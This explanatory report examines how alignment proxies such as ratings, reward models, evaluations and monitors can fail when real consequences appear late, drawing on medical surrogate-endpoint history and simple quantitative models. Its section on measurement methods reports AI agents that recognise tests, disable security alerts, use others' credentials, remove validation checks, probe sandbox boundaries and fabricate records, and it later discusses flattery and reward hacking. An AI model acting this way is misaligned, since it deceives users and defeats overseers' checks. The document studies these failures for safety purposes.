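# Reliability of alignment proxies under slow or delayed feedback

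## What alignment proxies are and where delay enters

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want it to do. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, gave business readers roughly that definition, and OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described the aim as AI that follows human intent and fits human values. Nobody can tell by looking at a model whether it will behave well everywhere, because most of the situations it will meet have not happened yet.

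Developers therefore rely on alignment proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want from a model. This target is good behaviour and good consequences, including in situations nobody has tested. Proxies include user ratings, test results, scores from another model, and the rate at which a monitor flags bad behaviour. A proxy can track the target well for years and then stop doing so. When the consequences of a model's behaviour take months to appear, the developer may not learn that a proxy has failed until long afterwards.

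### How a proxy gets into training

A language model is first trained to predict text in a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful or careful, so developers train it further, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system (the "agent") acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with higher rewards become more common. The reward is easy to define in chess, where the rules determine who won, but nobody knows how to write a formula that scores answers to a worried person's question about their savings.

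Reinforcement learning from human feedback gets around the missing formula by learning one from people. Raters read two or more responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and the reward model gives any new response a score. In a common version the scores translate into probabilities. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

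1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer the first. If the first leads by one point, the chance is about 73%. In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Raters are mostly no longer involved by then. The reward model can score millions of responses that no person will read, which makes the method practical and its scoring mistakes important.

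A rater's approval after a short read stands in for what is good for the user, and a prediction of that approval stands in for the approval itself. Either substitute can fail without the other. For example, a well-known fault of AI assistants is sycophancy, where the assistant agrees with a user's mistaken opinion or abandons a correct answer when the user asks "are you sure?". If raters tend to like agreement, a reward model that predicts their approval perfectly will still teach the assistant to flatter.

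### Training signals and measurements

Developers use proxies as training signals or as measurements. A proxy is a training signal when training pushes the model to raise it, as with the reward model's score. It is a measurement when it only informs people's decisions. The same test can be used either way, but it is much less trustworthy once it has become a training signal.

The reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a goal. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about schools a year later, and his example carries over better to AI. He thought achievement tests may be informative about pupils whose teachers are simply trying to teach well, but once teachers aim at the test scores, the scores become less informative and the teaching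 suffers.

In AI, how far a proxy departs from its target depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection pushes a model towards a high proxy score. The concern is divergence, where the proxy improves or holds steady while the target gets worse. The definition includes steady scores because a flat safety score looks reassuring, and a developer who watches only the score will have no reason to look further.

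Measurements are subject to optimisation pressure even when models are not trained on them. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, runs a safety test on each and releases the one with the best result. No version was rewarded for passing the test, but the developer has still selected for passing it, and the chosen version may have done best partly because of a quirk of the test. This pressure is much weaker than in direct training, where the algorithm makes a very large number of small adjustments to improve the score, but it accumulates if the developer keeps changing the training recipe until the same test comes out well.

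### Three kinds of measurement

On December 3, 2026, OpenAI published *How we measure alignment*, a short account of how it evaluates its own models. The company acknowledges that it cannot put a model in every possible environment, "so we rely on proxies". It then describes fixed evaluations, observation of models in training and use, and adversarial auditing by AI agents.

Fixed evaluations (OpenAI calls them "static evals") are set tasks with set criteria for a good response. OpenAI often writes one after finding a particular failure, then runs it on each new model to see whether the failure has come back. The evaluations in the system cards released with GPT-6.2 test whether agents get around explicit restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions or exceed their permissions, carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, or break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published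 rules for how its models should behave.

A fixed test is useful because its results can be compared across models. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that, on one such suite, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The company can investigate what caused the two-point drop, but the 17-point rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Thinking is harder to interpret, because the suite alone cannot show how much of the improvement would hold in situations its designers didn't anticipate.

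The main weakness that OpenAI admits in fixed evaluations is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. More capable models are better at spotting artificial data, inconsistent replies from software tools, and obstacles that look like bait. A test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be recognized as a test by the next, so a test can lose its value even if its wording, tasks and scoring stay the same. The resulting error does not always make a model look safer than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

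Observation avoids some of this by watching models at work. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour across training steps, and uses the flags to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run. Because this tracking influences which models come to exist, it carries some of the selection pressure described above. The company also monitors the work that models do for its staff. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent interpreted the instruction as also covering monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A test designer might never have thought of that misunderstanding.

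According to OpenAI, observation is limited by the work the models happen to receive and by what the monitors can recognise. Changes in users and tasks make it harder to compare an old model with a new one, and safeguards that block a harmful action also hide what the model would have done next. OpenAI's own researchers are also an unusual set of users. Rare failures require long observation. If a failure occurs independently in one conversation out of 10,000, a developer has to examine about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the monitor misses half of the failures, the number doubles to about 60,000.

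OpenAI combines the fixed test with observation in a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. When a task involves software tools, another language model simulates the tools' replies using a snapshot of the original files and the recorded exchanges. Every model then faces the same realistic work. But the simulated replies can be inconsistent, and a model that notices this may conclude that the setting is artificial, which reintroduces evaluation awareness.

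Adversarial auditing deliberately provokes failures because the worst ones may be too rare or too dangerous to wait for. OpenAI gives auditor agents a large amount of computing power to elicit misbehaviour from the model under study. An auditor changes the task or the environment, looks at the model's response, and adapts its next attempt. The audits have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, tried to cross the boundary of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to recover lost data, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI also uses these provoked failures to check whether its safeguards would catch unprovoked ones, and turns some of them into new fixed evaluations.

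HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese news account of the post, states plainly that auditing cannot by itself show how often the behaviour occurs in actual use. An auditor that tries 5,000 contrived situations and triggers the failure in three has shown that it is possible, but the ratio mostly reflects how cleverly the auditor searched, and ordinary users do not search that way. An audit that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since the model may be safe or the auditor may be weak.

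The company argues that the methods together give stronger evidence than any one of them alone, which seems right. An audit can find a failure that nobody had imagined, a fixed test can track it across models, and observation can give some idea of how often it occurs. But combining the methods helps less when they all miss the same thing, and they all miss consequences that have not happened yet.

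### Where delay enters

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant what to do with her savings for a house deposit. The assistant recommends putting all of it into a fund of technology shares. The explanation is clear and friendly, and she gives the answer the highest rating. Six months later the fund has lost a quarter of its value, she cannot afford the deposit, and she regrets asking.

The six months are the outcome delay, the time between a model's action and when people can observe its real consequence. The rating was available on the first day. If the developer trains the assistant on ratings, this one may have led it to give similar advice more often for most of that time.

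The next delay is detection delay, the time between a failure becoming observable and the developer noticing it. The woman knows that she has lost money, but she may blame the market or herself, and she has little reason to change her rating. Even if she did, one case would not tell the developer much, because the same poor advice would have pleased her in a half-year when shares rose. The developer needs enough cases to tell bad advice from bad luck, which in this example takes another three months.

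Correction delay is the time between noticing a failure and having a working fix in place. In this example, the fix might require new instructions for raters, a retrained reward model, a retrained assistant, and a check that the new assistant does not now refuse to discuss money at all. If this takes two months, the whole sequence takes eleven. A developer that releases a new model every three months will have released three successors by then, and each may have learned from the same misleading ratings.

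A developer can shorten the detection delay by surveying users and the correction delay by adding staff and computing power, but no amount of spending can shorten the six months it takes to see how the stock market performs. The developer can instead look for an earlier sign. A financial adviser who read the conversation that afternoon would have objected that money needed soon should not be entirely in shares. The adviser's opinion is probably a much better proxy than the user's rating, but it is still a proxy, and someone would have to check that advisers' opinions correlate with good results for users.

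Code is at the other extreme. An assistant writes a function, and a test fails within seconds. The outcome delay is close to zero, software detects the failure, and the assistant can try again at once. A developer can repeat this cycle thousands of times before the woman with the savings learns one thing about her investment. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI writes that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify objectively. Delay is one of several things that can make a quality hard to measure. If he is right, assistants should get better at passing code tests sooner than at giving advice that people are still glad of half a year later.

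However, quick feedback does not make a proxy valid. Code can pass every test because the assistant wrote it to fit those tests, and a security hole that no test covers may sit in the program for a year before an attacker finds it. Feedback arrives within seconds only for faults that the tests can reveal, and other faults are slow to appear, even in code.

The savings example also shows why better monitoring would not necessarily help. An agent that disables security alerts leaves evidence in the log that day, but a monitor that reads the conversation about the deposit finds a courteous exchange and a satisfied customer. A fixed evaluation would catch the advice only if its designer had thought of people who need their money soon. An auditor agent could perhaps get the assistant to give similar advice, but whoever judges the result would have to recognize it as reckless without having seen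 the loss.

### The questions for the evidence

Two separate questions apply to any proxy: whether it stays valid as developers train models against it and replace them with more capable ones, and how soon anyone would know if it failed. On the first, OpenAI concedes that the evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a valid proxy can take a long time to confirm, and an invalid one can fail in a way that everyone notices quickly.

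Faster AI research could change either answer, though the direction of the effect is not obvious in advance. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes capabilities as rapidly accelerating and says that the company has held back models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Decoder, says that Britain's AI safety institute has warned legislators that the ability to supervise these systems is advancing too slowly. If a developer went from releasing a new model every three months to releasing one every month, the six-month wait in the savings example would span six releases instead of two. But faster research might also produce better tests and speed up detection and repair.

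## When a quick measure can stand in for a slow outcome

Medical researchers have dealt with slow outcomes for much longer than AI researchers have. A trial of a heart drug may need years to show whether patients live longer, while the drug's effect on their heartbeat shows up within days. Statisticians use the term "surrogate" for an early measure that takes the place of a later outcome. Approval ratings, reward-model scores and test results are surrogates too. Medical researchers have often later measured the slow outcome as well, so there is a record of how reliable their surrogates were.

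### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice wrote that a surrogate should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint" (quoted in *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates). In other words, finding an effect on the surrogate in a trial must be a sound reason to conclude that there is an effect on the outcome.

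The central requirement is Prentice's condition: given the surrogate, the outcome no longer depends on the treatment. With S for the surrogate, Y for the outcome and Z for the treatment,

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists three further requirements: the treatment must affect the surrogate, the treatment must affect the outcome, and the outcome must depend on the surrogate.

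In AI, the treatment is a way of training a model. Suppose a developer pairs answers from an old model with answers from a newly trained one that received the same approval rating. If Prentice's condition holds, users who followed the new model's advice should be as well off half a year later as users who followed the old model's. If they are worse off, the training has changed something that matters to them and that the rating does not reflect.

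Correlation is a much weaker property. It means that among the current model's answers, those with higher ratings tend to turn out better. This may not hold when someone raises the ratings on purpose, because training can raise them through factors that had little effect on ratings before.

### How a good correlation can mislead

Suppose the approval S that an answer receives is the sum of its quality Q and its flattery F. The user's benefit Y some months later is quality minus flattery, because flattery leads people into bad decisions:

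S = Q + F

Y = Q − F

Across the current model's answers, Q and F are independent, with variances 4 and 1, so most of the variation in approval comes from quality. S and Y each have variance 4 + 1 = 5, and their covariance is 4 − 1 = 3, so their correlation is 3/5 = 0.6.

Now the developer trains the model on approval, which raises Q by 1 and F by 3 in every answer. Approval rises by 4 and later benefit falls by 2. A developer who had fitted a straight line to the old data would have expected later benefit to rise by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Checking the correlation again would not reveal this drop, because the training moved every answer by the same amount and left the correlation at 0.6.

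Prentice's condition fails here because a new answer brings 4.4 points less benefit on average than an old answer with the same approval. That gap is the 2 points of benefit lost plus the 2.4 that should have been gained. A different training method might have raised Q by 3 and F by 1. Approval would again have gone up by 4, so approval alone could not distinguish the two methods, but benefit would have gone up by 2.

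*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the surrogate paradox as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

In the example, approval is still useful for choosing among existing answers. If Q and F follow bell curves, an existing answer that scores 5 points above average will typically have 4 extra points of quality and 1 of flattery, so picking it is a good idea. Approval becomes less reliable when training produces answers with a mix of quality and flattery that was rare among the old ones.

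Something similar can happen when a drug affects survival directly as well as through the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a treatment that improves the surrogate but also carries a long-term risk of fatal poisoning. If that risk grows in step with the benefit, a better surrogate result may bring no gain in survival.

Even Prentice's condition does not rule out the paradox if researchers look only at averages. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes this point about a whole family of earlier criteria, including Prentice's. Suppose benefit depends only on approval, and answers with approval 0, 1 and 10 bring benefits of 0, 1 and 1.2. The old model always scores 1. The new one scores 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. Average approval doubles from 1 to 2, but average benefit drops from 1 to 0.24, because an answer with approval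 1 already provides most of the benefit of one with approval 10. A developer who looked at the full distribution of scores would see that four-fifths of the new model's answers score 0.

One can object that Prentice asks for too much. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic, since the surrogate has to account for the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 guideline, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. It seems right that an imperfect surrogate can still be useful.

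A quick measure only needs to be good enough for the decision at hand. To judge whether it is, a developer has to know roughly how large its error is and what makes that error grow.

### What theory predicts for trained models

The worked example assumed that training would do damage by raising flattery more than quality. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) derive this kind of damage from the way an agent maximises reward. They start from the difference between things people want for their own sake and things they want as a means to something else. An assistant that learns only from someone's choice of vegetables over ice cream cannot tell whether that person loves vegetables or dislikes them but cares about health.

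Their model has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state, the "instrumental goal", where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state. The best policy is always to move on, and the worst is to stay in the intermediate state and lose a point at every step.

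Suppose the proxy reward is correct everywhere except at the intermediate state, which the agent has to pass through. There, the proxy reward is M/20 instead of −1. Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01, so that the agent waits about 100 steps for each chance to move on. Always moving on earns about 1.03 per step in proxy reward, while staying at the intermediate state earns 5. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step instead of the 0.97 it could have had. With this proxy, the agent stays whenever ε is below 1/19.

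Before training, reaching the intermediate state could have been an excellent surrogate for success, because every agent that reached it went on to the goal. Once an agent earns reward for being in that state, reaching it no longer predicts success.

The general theorem covers any proxy that blends the true reward with "value", meaning the reward a state is expected to lead to. Suppose the share of value in the blend never falls below some fixed minimum, however small. Then, for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that maximises the proxy ends up with a true reward of −1.

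Marklund and colleagues also explain where such a blend could come from. People who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that seems more likely to lead to a good outcome, but the usual way of training a reward model assumes they are judging only what happened in the clip. If each clip is a single step and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals value up to a constant. Slow outcomes make the problem worse because raters who cannot wait for the result have to judge by what they expect.

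The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It applies only to the three-state example, and it assumes that the final reward is very large but rarely reachable and that the agent finds the best policy for the proxy over unlimited time. Marklund and colleagues say their definition of blending is probably too strict for real settings. They expect trouble more broadly where good outcomes are hard to repeat and promising intermediate steps are easy to repeat.

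Video games provide some evidence for this. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key, but the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Anyone watching can see that it is stuck. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist whose failure would be harder to notice. It treats compulsive handwashing by having patients hold off for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the reward model scores each short success highly, and a cured patient brings no further reward, the therapist earns the most reward by continuing to produce one-minute successes. Each session would look like progress, and the failure would become visible only months later, when the patient still wasn't cured.

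Developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model, and this limit also affects how much harm a flawed reward can do. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse the standard form of the limit. Training maximises the average reward minus λ times a penalty, where the penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the original model's. A large λ keeps the model close to where it started. The ideal solution has an exact form:

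new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / λ)

If the reward model overrates an answer by N, that answer gets an extra factor of e^(N/λ). Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss in true reward, compared with training on a perfect reward, is a covariance that contains this factor. Halving λ squares the factor. For an answer overrated by one point, it is about 2.7 when λ = 1, 7.4 when λ = 0.5, and 22,000 when λ = 0.1.

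Suppose the original model gives a good answer 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. The true reward is 1 for the good answer and 0 for the bad one, but the flawed reward model gives the bad answer a 2.

| λ | Bad answers after training on the flawed reward | Bad answers after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 60% | under 0.01% |
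| 0.1 | 99.6% | under 0.01% |

With a tight constraint, the flaw does little damage, and a developer might reasonably conclude that the reward model is fine. As λ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the bad answer goes from rare to usual, although the reward model has not changed. The exponential growth in loss levels off once nearly every answer is bad. In earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under hard optimisation.

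The result describes a model that has reached the exact optimum of the training objective, but real training often falls well short. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on summarising and safety tasks, both gained much less reward than the theoretical maximum for the same amount of drift. Drawing many answers and keeping the one with the highest score came close to that maximum.

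Monteiro Paes and colleagues also assume that the errors of different reward models cancel out on average. If so, averaging n reward models shrinks the remaining loss in proportion to 1/√n. They leave systematic errors, arguably the most worrying kind, to future work. If raters in general like flattery, averaging a hundred reward models trained on their ratings will not remove the resulting error.

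### The arrhythmia trial

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent premature heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed these extra beats, so it was reasonable to expect them to save lives. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the US registry entry, describes how the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this. The institute first ran a pilot study with 500 patients, which was too small to show any effect on deaths, and then started the full trial at 27 centres in June 1987.

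The patients had had a heart attack and now had at least six premature beats an hour, but few or no symptoms. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), investigators gave each patient one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine, and checked with a portable heart recorder whether the extra beats went away. They did in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to receive a drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. So everyone in the drug groups had already had a good result on the surrogate.

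After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were these:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Patients on the drugs died at about 2.5 times the rate of patients on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The drugs increased deaths from arrhythmia, which they were supposed to prevent. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators also stopped the moricizine part in August 1991 because of excess deaths.

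Both drugs were already on the market. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a 1989 editorial by the cardiologist James Maloney, reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them. It took a large randomised comparison to reveal the extra deaths, which doctors would have found very hard to notice in their own patients. Among 20 patients like those in the trial, a doctor would expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and about one without them, and heart-attack survivors die fairly often anyway.

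Ranking treatments by the number of premature beats could also have led researchers to pass over a drug that worked. Maloney points out that beta blockers improved survival in such patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing those beats.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the trial's result to many kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied. One also cannot simply multiply the excess death rate by the 200,000 people taking the drugs, because many of them were being treated for other conditions.

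### The record of accelerated approval

The arrhythmia trial is famous because it went so badly, so it is a poor guide to how often surrogates fail. Cancer drugs give a better estimate of that rate. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions on the basis of a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial.

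According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), Edward Cliff, Ian Liu and Aaron Kesselheim at Harvard identified 46 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, so each had at least five years for its confirmatory trial. The drug went on to show clinical benefit in 43% of cases, but the FDA converted 63% to regular approval. Another 22% were withdrawn from the market, and the remaining 15% still had trials under way after a median of 6.3 years.

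The 43% figure does not mean that the other 57% failed. Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024) notes that seven confirmatory trials had no efficacy results yet, and that the researchers did not count evidence from other large studies. Excluding those seven trials, about 20 of 39, or roughly half, showed benefit.

The gap between 43% and 63% is more troubling, because it means that at least nine of the 46 uses received regular approval without a demonstrated clinical benefit. The FDA relied on overall survival for 40% of the 48 conversions in the wider sample, and for most of the rest it relied on another surrogate, such as the time before the cancer grew or whether tumours shrank. In those cases, the FDA used one early measure to confirm another without a measurement of the slow outcome.

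The timing of results can also mislead. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 102 confirmatory trials from 1992 to 2022, of which 34 (33%) found a survival benefit. Drugs with a survival benefit moved from accelerated to full approval in a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the rest. Anyone who judged the programme after two or three years would have seen a disproportionate number of its successes.

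### What validation gained and what it took

Defenders of surrogates can reply that waiting for survival data also leads to deaths. If the FDA had insisted on that data from the start, patients would have gone without the good drugs as well as the bad ones. Patients could already get the drugs with a survival benefit during the 2.15 years before full approval.

In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) looked at 90 uses of cancer drugs with accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that early access gave patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, 76,164 additional years of life. They also mention that imatinib, which greatly improved the outlook for people with chronic myeloid leukaemia, reached patients early through this route.

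These benefits were very uneven. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the years gained, and only 45% of patients received a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit. The estimate also depends on modelling. When a prescription could have been for more than one use, Naci and colleagues assigned it to the one with a survival benefit, which probably pushes the total up somewhat. Still, the figures do not seem to support abandoning surrogates.

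Most of these cancer surrogates were never statistically validated, and Naci and colleagues describe their link to survival as weak to moderate. Cholesterol is a better-established surrogate. Simvastatin, which lowers it, was on the market for about five years before a trial proved that the drug reduced heart disease, and then only in people who already had the disease. *Hard, harder, hardest* explains that a validated surrogate lets researchers evaluate a future treatment much more quickly, because they can translate the treatment's effect on the surrogate into an expected effect on patients.

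To validate a surrogate, researchers usually collect many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome, then check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. A surrogate can fail this test even if patients with better readings live longer, and the reverse can also happen. The method requires waiting for the slow outcome in every one of those trials, so the surrogate saves time only on later drugs.

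*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* warns that a marker may meet the criteria for one intervention and fail them for others. Evidence from ten cholesterol drugs of the same type is a good reason to trust cholesterol as a marker for an eleventh, but a much weaker reason to trust it for a drug that works differently.

### A drug does not respond to the measure

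Monitoring patients' heartbeats did not change the flecainide molecule. Drug companies choose which molecules to develop based partly on surrogate measures, so medicine has some optimisation pressure. But once a company has chosen a molecule, measuring its effects does not change it, so a trial of that molecule is still informative ten years later.

A model in training changes in response to the measure, including in ways that raise the score without helping anyone. In the worked example, a point of flattery adds as much to approval as a point of quality. If the same amount of training can add either one point of quality or three points of flattery, training on the approval score alone will favour flattery.

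This undermines the kind of validation that worked for drugs. Suppose a developer has tried ten training methods and waited for the real outcomes each time. Every method added one point of flattery for every four points of quality, so benefit always rose by 0.6 for each point of approval. By medical standards, approval would be an excellent surrogate. But an eleventh method that optimises harder may find an easier way to please raters, and then the ten earlier results would be weak evidence about its benefit. The surrogate would be safe to train on only if Prentice's condition held for every model the training could produce, including those whose outcomes nobody has had time to observe.

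## How delay limits detection and correction

A developer who does not trust an early measure can wait for the real outcome, but waiting creates its own problems. Rare failures take a long time to show up, their causes become hard to trace, harm builds up in the meantime, and corrections based on old information can go too far. Unless a source is named, the numbers below are invented for illustration.

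### Rare failures need many observations

The chance of missing a failure of rate p in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n ≈ 3/p. This gives the earlier figure of 30,000 runs for a 1-in-10,000 failure. A developer might complete that many in an afternoon if the failure is visible in the conversation.

Now suppose the harm appears only after 90 days, and the developer can follow up 1,000 runs a day. Collecting the runs takes 30 days, and the last outcome arrives 90 days later:

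30,000 / 1,000 + 90 = 120 days

In that time the developer will have released two more models if it releases one every 60 days, or four if it releases one every 30. Following up ten times as many runs would reduce the total only to 93 days.

A developer also cannot tell from one failure whether a new model is worse than the old one. They would need about 235,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 2 in 10,000 from 1 in 10,000 at the usual 5% significance level. At 1,000 runs a day per model, that takes nearly eight months, plus the 90-day wait.

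The arithmetic also assumes that the runs are independent. If 30,000 runs come from 300 companies, and the failure depends on how each company has set up its software, the developer has closer to 300 observations. Whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure can also make a large difference. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed all ten of its test attempts at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it could make at least 169 attempts in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The figure drops to 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than in the tests, which the tests cannot confirm.

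Better statistics can help developers estimate the risk of failures that testing has not yet revealed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a rule for when to stop testing. After each run, the rule updates an upper bound on the probability that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure, and the developer can stop once the bound is low enough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, even if it has not yet produced one, and uses the riskiest questions to forecast failures at a much larger scale.

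But a person or an automated judge still has to recognise a bad answer. The stopping rule can use an inexpensive judge for many runs, but it also needs some correct labels. If those labels take 90 days to arrive, the bound will apply to a model that the developer may already have replaced.

### Causes become hard to trace

When a bad outcome appears, the developer has to work out what caused it. If the developer releases a new model every 30 days, an outcome that takes 90 days to appear comes from a model three releases old. The developer can use a log to identify which model gave a particular answer, but a person who used the assistant throughout those 90 days received advice from several models.

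The users may have changed as well. Suppose 10% of first-time investors come to regret an assistant's advice, compared with 2% of experienced investors. If the share of first-time investors rises from 20% to 30%, the overall rate of regret goes from 3.6% to 4.4%, even though the assistant is no worse. The developer can adjust for this if it knows who is new to investing, but not for differences it never recorded. New software tools can mislead the developer in the same way.

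Online platforms have had this problem for years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities compared how they predict long-run effects from short experiments. Even the platforms' long experiments often do not test one fixed change, because teams keep updating the product while the experiment runs. The result reflects a sequence of changes, and the participants consider how to separate their effects an open problem.

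Outcomes that arrive late are also less useful for checking a proxy, because they show how the proxy related to later benefit for an older model. Predicting long-term outcomes from short-term ones requires that relation to stay the same between experiments, as *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains in the context of large technology companies.

### Harm accumulates while nobody knows

The number of failures before a developer notices a problem is the failure rate times the number of uses a day times the number of days that pass. At a million uses a day, a 1-in-10,000 failure happens 100 times a day. Suppose each failure takes 90 days to cause visible harm. If the developer notices the problem on day 120, there have been 12,000 failures, but only the 3,000 from the first 30 days have had time to cause visible harm. The harm from the other 9,000 has yet to appear. A fix that takes 60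 more days adds 6,000 failures, and doubling the number of daily uses doubles all of these failure counts.

Even extremely rare failures recur at a large enough scale. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the example of more than a billion people continuously running AI agents, in which a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. Testers would need about three billion runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that failure at least once.

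Frequent releases can reduce the harm from a fault confined to a single model. If the developer replaces that model after 30 days, there are 3,000 failures instead of 12,000, even if nobody ever discovers the fault. Replacing the model does not help if the next one inherits the fault, as it might if the developer trains both on the same misleading ratings.

### Late corrections can overshoot

Suppose an assistant recommends risky investments too readily. Complaints come in, so the developer makes it more cautious. For the next few months, the complaints are still about advice given before the change, but the developer thinks the fix was too weak and makes the assistant more cautious again. By the time the complaints stop, the assistant refuses to discuss money at all.

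A simple equation describes this:

x′(t) = d − k · x(t − T)

Here x is the error, positive when the assistant is too reckless and negative when it is too cautious, and x′ is how fast the error changes. The drift d is the error that development adds each month. The correction strength k is the size of the monthly correction as a multiple of the observed error, and the correction acts in the direction opposite to the observed error. T is the total delay, so the developer responds to the error as it was T months ago.

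If the error settles, it settles at d/k, where corrections cancel the drift. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes when such a loop settles. He measures time in units that make k equal to 1, so his delay corresponds to kT here. When kT is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the error can approach d/k smoothly. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the error swings above and below d/k by less each time, and above π/2 the swings grow.

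Take a drift of 1 point a month, a correction strength of 0.25 and a delay of 4 months, and then double the speed of development:

| | d | k | T | kT | d/k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Swings die out |
| Development and corrections twice as fast | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Swings grow |
| Development twice as fast, corrections unchanged | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 8 | Swings die out, but the error settles at twice the level |
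| Development, corrections and feedback all twice as fast | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Swings die out in half the time |

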